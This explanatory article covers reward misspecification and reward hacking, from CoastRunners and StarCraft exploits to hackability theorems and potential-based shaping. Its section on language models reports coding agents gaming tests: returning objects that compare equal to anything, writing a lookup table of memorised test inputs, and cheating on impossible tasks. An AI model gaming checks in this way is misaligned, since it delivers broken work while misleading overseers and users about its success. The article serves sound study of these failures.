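# Reward misspecification and the exploitation of simulated objectives by learned agents

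## What is reward misspecification, and how do agents exploit it?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score a learning system is trained to raise and what its designer wants. A designer who wants a robot to walk or a program to win a race has to express that goal as a numerical score, and the learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that raises the score. Where the score differs from the goal, the highest-scoring behaviour may be something nobody wanted. Researchers have encountered this problem since at least the 1990s in artificial evolution and reinforcement learning, and it now also affects the training of language models.

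### Two ways of learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. At each step it observes the environment's state, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game's screen, then takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until a termination condition or a time limit ends it.

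Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because future rewards are discounted, a steady stream of small rewards can be worth more than a large reward at the end of a long task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a single reward of 200 that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 73 today, while one point at every step, forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more frequent, and the designer's purpose affects this adjustment only through the reward values.

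Evolutionary algorithms also optimize a number that the designer chooses, but they do so by selecting among candidates over many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, all of which a computer can supply. The program copies a digital genome, which may encode a robot's body, its controller or both, and changes the copies at random. A fitness function then scores each candidate, and those with higher scores leave more offspring. For a legged robot, the fitness function might measure how far it walks before it falls. An evolutionary algorithm can work with a single score for a candidate's whole lifetime, whereas reinforcement learning can use a reward at every step.

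Both methods need many trials, so researchers usually run them in a simulator. Simulated physics often runs much faster than real time, which lets an experimenter run far more generations than physical hardware would allow. Games also take few resources to run, and Dharna and colleagues note a further advantage, which is that game makers have spent years tuning scores and feedback to teach human players difficult skills. But a simulator contains only the physics and rules that somebody wrote into it. Much that a designer takes for granted about the world is missing, and the agent cannot learn it from anywhere else.

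### Proxy reward and true reward

A true reward would capture what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is the score that training maximises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a reward as misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true reward. A proxy that doubles every true reward is therefore not misspecified, because the order stays the same. The definition is a little broad for practical purposes, since a proxy that swaps the two worst behaviours may do no damage. The differences to worry about are those that can change which behaviour scores best.

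*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of learning the harder task of lifting and placing the block, the agent learned to flip it over, which also raised its bottom face. Once somebody has seen the flipped block, it is obvious that the specification should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

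Rewarding only the real goal often fails because agents reach it too rarely to learn from it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that success, but an untrained agent practically never achieves it, so a sparse reward, given only on success, leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, cannot be measured directly. For language models, the proxy reward typically comes from human annotations, another model's judgements or programs that check answers.

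Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Both names suggest cunning, but the behaviour does not require it, as with the NetHack agents, which had no information that camping was unwelcome. When discussing reward hacking, people often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

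Not every error in a reward leads to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful cases. If the proxy reward scores a bad output above the best one, maximising the proxy can lead to the bad output. If it scores the bad output above the policy's starting average but below the best output, training may stay near the bad output for a while and improve slowly. This slow progress calls for a different fix than hacking does.

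### CoastRunners

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of reward hacking, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

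The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It did not finish the course, and it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players and, according to OpenAI, higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

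The exploit depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. It required a rule that rewarded hits, targets that reappeared, and a place where a boat could reach several of them in one tight loop. The same rule would have worked tolerably well on a different course. If the targets had not reappeared, the boat could have scored only three hits in the lagoon before having to move on for more points. If the three targets had been far apart, circling them might have scored less than completing a lap. Dharna and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment in which it will operate. They think it unlikely that the agent would have circled forever on a course without the lagoon. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI's post reports no run with the targets moved or the reappearance switched off.

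Accounts differ on where the points for targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues call them a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning towards a goal seldom reached by chance. According to OpenAI, the points were already part of the game, and the team used its existing scoring system. That system worked for people because they already knew they were in a race.

### Flawed scores and loose environments

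Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is faulty, and the agent earns points for the wrong thing while staying within the intended workings of the environment. Designers usually fix this by changing what earns reward. In the second, the scoring rule may be sensible, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers usually fix the bug or add a constraint that everyone had taken for granted. Lehman and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2018 between misspecified fitness functions and "unintended debugging", in which evolved solutions reveal faults in the software or hardware. Hacking through the environment is usually called simulator exploitation, and many examples of it involve errors in physics engines.

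Two episodes from one benchmark show both kinds. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, a team of agents fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers wanted the agents to win, but they rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Instead of finishing off Protoss units, the agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again to earn more reward.

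In other early experiments on the same benchmark, without the shaping reward, the rewards rose steadily and the researchers believed that training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside that area, the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, took over the units and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer take over. *AI Finds A Way* lists the case under environment flaws because of this fix, but says it would have listed the same behaviour under scoring flaws if the team had penalised the agents for the hand-over.

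This is why Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds "fuzzy". Reward and environment together define the task, and a designer can often close a loophole by changing either one. Their paper describes a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020). In early versions the playing field had no edge, so the hiding team picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The experimenters changed both the environment and the reward, enclosing the field and adding a penalty for leaving it. The collection lists CoastRunners as a scoring flaw, but it could equally have been listed as an environment flaw, since moving the targets might have fixed it. The division is better for classifying repairs than behaviour, but it is still useful because a team that checks only its reward function will miss faults in the environment.

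The hand-over case also shows that a rising reward curve looks the same whether the agent is learning the task or avoiding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises engineers to log measures of real success separately from the training reward, and treats a reward that rises while those measures worsen as the sign of reward hacking.

### Neighbouring failures

Reward hacking is easily confused with poor performance, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation. A poor policy does badly on the proxy as well, and Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) reserves the term for clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". Reward tampering is interference with the reward signal, as when a system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, earned every point under the rules of the game. Goal misgeneralisation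 occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a semi-formal definition of it by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022).

Distinguishing an exploit from a good idea is harder. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo shocked expert players with the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a single spectrum of unexpected solutions. They concede that no objective method tells the two apart, since the difference lies in the designer's intention. For someone who only wants to test whether a learning algorithm can raise a score, the flipped block even counts as a success. Krakovna and colleagues also conclude that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that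 a weaker one would miss, so a reward that gave good results with one learner can fail with a better one, even if the task hasn't changed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) gives formal conditions under which a proxy cannot be exploited in this way, and these conditions are very strict.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about reward hacking began as stories told in laboratories and at conferences. To collect these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, with the people who had submitted them as co-authors. Krakovna started her public list in 2018 by merging several existing ones and inviting additions through a form, and by April 2020 it held about 60 examples. *AI Finds A Way*,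 from August 2026, adds 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented in the scientists' own words, and the rest come from publications and interviews. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, and focuses on surprises that turned up during other work. Some of these surprises, such as AlphaGo's move, are not hacks.

First-hand accounts are good evidence that an exploit can happen. Some also show why it happened, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour disappeared. Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed near some animated water and flowers in the first town, where the animation kept producing "new" screens. When he raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent went on to explore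 the rest of the map. The collections also show similar exploits arising under quite different algorithms, which suggests that the cause lies in the task rather than in one training method.

The collections can't show how often exploitation happens, because none includes a count of all training runs, including the uneventful ones. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a selection of "greatest hits". To be included, a case had to be noticed, remembered, submitted and chosen over others. Runs in which the proxy worked well had no reason to appear, and neither did small exploits that looked like ordinary competence, so the collections could make exploitation seem either more or less common than it is. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but this ranks kinds of surprise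 and doesn't give a rate per experiment. The collections are also not independent samples. CoastRunners appears in both DeepMind's 2020 post and *AI Finds A Way*, and Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, who each had a leading part in an earlier collection, are co-authors of the latest.

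## Why can a higher proxy score mean a worse result?

The collected anecdotes show that agents exploit their scores, but many proxies work well for a long stretch of training before they fail. To see how this can happen, suppose a delivery robot earns a point of proxy reward each time it scans a parcel at a doorstep, while its owner wants customers to receive their parcels. The robot has three possible policies.

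| Policy | Proxy return (scans) | True return (parcels received) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver eight parcels, scanning each once | 8 | 8 |
| Deliver two parcels, scanning each five times | 10 | 2 |

While the robot is too clumsy to rescan a parcel, training can only move it from idling to delivering, so both returns rise together. An owner who compared them at this stage would find a perfect match. Once the robot is able to rescan, it can gain two more points of proxy return by doing so, but the owner loses six parcels. The reward function is the same throughout, and the only change is that the robot can reach more policies.

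### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, turned this observation into a definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

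A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The robot's rewards are hackable because switching from delivering to rescanning does this. Ties alone do not make a pair hackable. If rescanning earned 8 points instead of 10, no change among the three policies would raise one return and lower the other, so the pair would be unhackable.

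The proxy and true rewards become a hackable pair again once the robot can act at random. If it delivers on nine days out of ten and idles on the tenth, its average proxy and true returns are both 7.2. Switching from this policy to rescanning raises the proxy return to 8 but cuts the true return to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever its dynamics.

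The reason is that return is linear in how often a policy visits each situation. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s. Then

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Policies with equal return lie on flat, parallel surfaces, like the contour lines of an evenly sloping hill. If two rewards point in different directions, their contours cross at every point, and next to each crossing there is a wedge in which one return rises while the other falls. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region with no gaps, so some policies always lie in the wedge. The wedge vanishes only when the two rewards point the same way or when one of them has no slope at all.

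Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Excluding bad policies that a competent algorithm would never settle on is not enough, because the policies within some small margin of the best proxy return still fill a solid region, so the theorem applies to them. The same is true of policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies the same way as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies, stopping when the pair ties, just before it changes places.

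One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible combinations of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen but are worth less. In this example, a proxy can safely omit details as long as they never outweigh the ones it includes, but a designer has no easy way to check this for a task with millions of states.

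Most modern training algorithms adjust action probabilities continuously, so the strict version of the theorem is the relevant one. But a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. Even a proxy that differs only very slightly from the true reward is hackable, and maximising it may sacrifice almost no true reward. The definition is also symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against the proxy, although training would hardly ever find such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". They conclude that designers cannot rely on the proxy alone and have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

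### Why the true reward first rises and then falls

Hackability concerns pairs of policies and does not specify the order in which training reaches them. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this order in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same space of visit counts. The region that policies fill is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. Training on the proxy moves the policy through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

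A room with straight walls illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose the proxy return increases towards the east and the true return towards the north-east, 45 degrees away. A walker heading east gains 1 unit of proxy return and about 0.71 units of true return per metre. Eventually the walker meets a wall and slides along it to gain more proxy return. If the wall runs 30 degrees south of east, each metre still adds 0.87 units of proxy return and 0.26 units of true return. If it runs 70 degrees south of east, each metre adds 0.34 units of proxy return but loses 0.42 units of true return. The two directions are still 45 degrees apart, but this wall blocks every move that would increase both returns.

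In a realistic task the path meets many walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the steepest path to the next. Smaller gains mean that the path is running along walls more nearly perpendicular to the proxy's direction, where the true return is more likely to fall. This is why the damage comes late. A proxy at a small angle to the true reward is safer because only a wall almost perpendicular to the proxy's direction can then turn the path against the true reward.

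To see how often the drop occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments (grids, cliffs, decision trees and random transition tables) and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they increased the optimisation pressure. The rate could be much higher or lower for rewards that engineers write, since these experiments used random rewards in small environments.

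The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. After each update, divide the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy has moved in the space of visit counts. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions in which visit counts can vary. In the room, ‖R‖ is 1 and sin(45°) is about 0.71. The walker may continue along the first wall, where the gain is 0.87, and must stop at the second, where it is 0.34.

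This rule prevented the drop in every one of their experiments, but it often reduced true return, with average losses from about 10 percent in the random environments to about 44 percent in the cliff environments. It loses return because it halts training once any reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if nearly all the others, perhaps including the true one, would keep rising. The designer also needs a trustworthy value of θ. If the real angle is larger, the rule can fail as badly as unrestricted training, and if θ is set too high, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They recommend the rule for cases where avoiding the drop is essential.

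### Judging a proxy against a reference policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, a useful definition has to separate tolerable proxies from the rest. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines an ordinary range of behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with the goal within it. For road traffic, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated among human drivers.

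They therefore define a proxy relative to a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy achieves a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement rules out rewards that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the reference policy sets the threshold, a mediocre result does not automatically count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

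Whether rescanning counts as hacking now depends on which reference policy the designer picks. It is hacking if the reference robot delivers eight parcels, but an improvement if the reference robot delivers only one, because with rescanning two customers get their parcels. This dependence seems acceptable for a practical definition, provided that the reference is a policy somebody would really have used.

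Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation. Measure each return in standard deviations of its reward under the reference policy. Then, for any policy that stays within situations the reference policy can reach,

gain in true return ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies depart from those of the reference policy. It is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the reference policy rarely visits. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 means the true return has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the right-hand side is −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

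So they train on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language model training usually penalises changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead, but small changes in action can add up in tasks with many steps. In a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each decision drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Its visit frequencies were not close to the reference policy's, even though its actions looked close. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, where higher (less negative) numbers are better.

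| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with visit-frequency penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic and glucose control, the penalised policies achieved about five-sixths of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic task they achieved about a ninth. The penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, whether it is an exploit or a better strategy than the reference policy ever tried. These results also come from the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who cannot measure the true return would have trouble picking.

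### The experiments of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt

The traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested whether more capable agents hack more. Pan and colleagues used four environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
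- In the pandemic simulator, modelled on Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of social distancing each day, seeing test results but not true infection numbers.
- In the glucose simulator, the policy chooses an insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the policy flies and fires a plane over a river.

They wrote nine proxies for these tasks, of three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed only near the ramp. For each proxy, they trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and compared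 the true returns.

| Environment | Proxy | Kind | Did true return fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the ramp only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
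| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True return fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions, because the behaviour changes in kind at some threshold of capability. In the highway ramp task, where the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change could not have been predicted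 by plotting the smaller networks' results. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such shifts automatically, with mixed success.

In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of restricting people before they see many infections. The glucose result depends even more on how the true reward is defined. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the patient's total costs. *Correlated Proxies* instead treats health as the true reward and uses a proxy that prioritises the cost of insulin. Both versions show that optimising one quantity can damage another, but the "true" reward is only the quantity that the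 experimenters held back from training.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, they used a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training first raised and then lowered the true return. The same proxy appears to have done no harm when they varied network size, so a proxy that is harmless when one kind of capability increases can still do harm when another does. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy return roughly constant while the true return fell. In the pandemic task, more testing for infection also left the proxy return about the same, while the true return fell slightly.

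Poor correlation between the rewards doesn't explain these results. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true returns over 30 runs of each policy they checked, and found a clear positive correlation in most tasks, even where hacking occurred. The correlation was negative only in the ramp task with speed as its proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between rewards based on average speed and journey time when they sampled ordinary, human-like driving. The two findings are compatible because a correlation holds for a particular range of behaviour, and training changes the behaviour.

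### How general is the effect of capability?

Results from four environments show that greater capability can make hacking worse, and the abrupt shifts show that extrapolating from weaker agents is unsafe. The results don't establish that capability usually makes hacking worse, because the experimenters chose the nine proxies, four of the nine caused no fall in true return as networks grew, and three of the four abrupt shifts came from the traffic simulator. In Riverraid, with the penalty on shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so the true return rose along with the proxy. More capable agents can find more policies, and the new ones may include better ways of doing the task as well as exploits.

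Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 show more clearly that further optimisation is dangerous than that larger models are. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on an incomplete set of tests that left three loopholes open. One loophole was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The model's score on the complete tests, which were hidden from it, peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. The score on the complete tests rose and fell as in the three-policy example, in a setting where the experimenters knew that exploits were available.

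More search after training can have a similar effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Extra rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

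Several results on model size and general ability show the opposite trend from Pan and colleagues' results. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps for stronger models, though no model closed the gap completely. Some of that trend must reflect competence, because a weak programmer's honest code also produces a gap if it breaks when features interact. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to Pan and colleagues' experiment because it compares models of different sizes under the same training rewards, on safety questions about images. Hacking became less frequent between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, but with the better of two reward designs the rate was still 11.9 percent at the largest size. The worse design rewarded the wrong behaviour at every size.

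*ImpossibleBench* (2025) sets coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, and GPT-5, the best performer at the time, cheated in 54.0 percent of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found less hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, and no significant trend over time across all the models it covered. Differences in how companies train their models could explain much of this, and such comparisons can't separate the effects of training from those of ability.

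Part of the disagreement goes away if hacking depends on a model's ability relative to the difficulty of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and most of them cheated more as the games got harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from training two small models that could earn reward either by solving problems or by hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the experimenters put a tighter limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. A larger model may thus hack less than a smaller one on the same task, because honest work earns it more reward, and hack more when given a task it cannot do.

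## What happens when an agent is rewarded for getting closer to a goal?

Many tasks require getting something to a place, such as a delivery robot to a doorstep or a gripper to a door handle. The simplest reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so an untrained agent gets no reward until it arrives by accident. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used this kind of reward to train simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. When the arm happened to reach the goal, the run quickly converged on the best policy. In many other runs, the arm never reached the goal, and the return stayed at zero throughout training.

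Rewarding an agent for getting closer to a goal gives it something to learn from in the first episode. If each metre towards the goal earns a point, even random movement produces some steps that score better than others, and the algorithm can reinforce them. But the designer wants the agent to reach the goal, and the agent can earn points by approaching it repeatedly without ever getting there.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

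The classic failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle while also learning to ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

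Suppose an agent starts 10 metres from a goal. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for each metre it moves closer, and it loses no points for moving away. Going straight to the goal earns 20 points, 10 for the distance and 10 for the goal. An agent that alternates between moving one metre forward and one metre back for 100 steps moves closer 50 times and earns 50 points.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 100 steps of going back and forth are still worth more than the direct ride, at 31.9 points against 18.7. The prize for reaching the goal would have to be much larger to change this. If the episode has no time limit, the prize must be about 49 points before an agent one metre away does better to finish than to keep going back and forth, and about 499 points if γ = 0.999. A designer who sets the prize by trial and error would have to set it again after changing the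 discount factor.

The shield exploit in StarCraft works in the same way, with damage in place of metres. The default reward in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is given for damage dealt and enemy units killed, with a bonus for winning. The benchmark also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its designers encourage everyone to use the default so that results are comparable. In the early version that Dharna and colleagues describe, a team could take 50 points off a Protoss shield, wait for it to regrow and take off the same 50 again. The team earned 100 points, but the enemy was no weaker than after the first attack. Killing the unit would have ended this source of reward. In both cases the agent can collect the reward for the same progress twice, because there is no penalty for losing that progress in between.

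### Charging for retreat

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for retreating as much as it earned by advancing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this repair, which is known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns every state a number for how promising it is. Each step then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

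F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way. Only the first and last potentials remain, so the route between them doesn't affect the sum.

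For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 0.99 and a start 10 metres away. Moving one metre forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90, or −0.891 after one step of discounting, so the two moves together earn 0.199. Standing still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, or 0.1 + 0.099 = 0.199 over two steps, so going back and forth now earns exactly as much as standing still.

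If the agent waits forever, its tenths of a point add up to 10 after discounting. If it rides to the goal, where the potential is zero, its shaping rewards also add up to 10, whichever route it takes. The two choices therefore differ only in the reward for reaching the goal. A StarCraft designer could apply the same method by setting Φ to minus the enemies' remaining health and shields. Each time the enemies recovered, the team would then lose about as much reward as its next attack earned.

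### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any potential Φ. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) briefly explains why. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

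Shaping shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same constant, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. A potential-shaped reward thus passes the strict test of Skalse and colleagues, which nearly all other proxies fail. But it passes only relative to the reward it supplements, so shaping preserves any mistake in that reward, such as rewarding the agent for touching the door handle when the designer wants the door open.

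*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) restates the theorem's converse. If a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, there are some dynamics and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. Such a reward can still be safe in a particular task, as a reward per metre is for a train that cannot reverse, but a designer who does not know the dynamics cannot be sure of this in advance.

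The guarantee is also easy to lose. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts arbitrary advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid, and learns a potential from it while the agent trains. They claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. The original experiments had used only good advice, so they had not revealed the problem. A corrected version preserved the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues recommended a simpler method, which steers the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces this influence.

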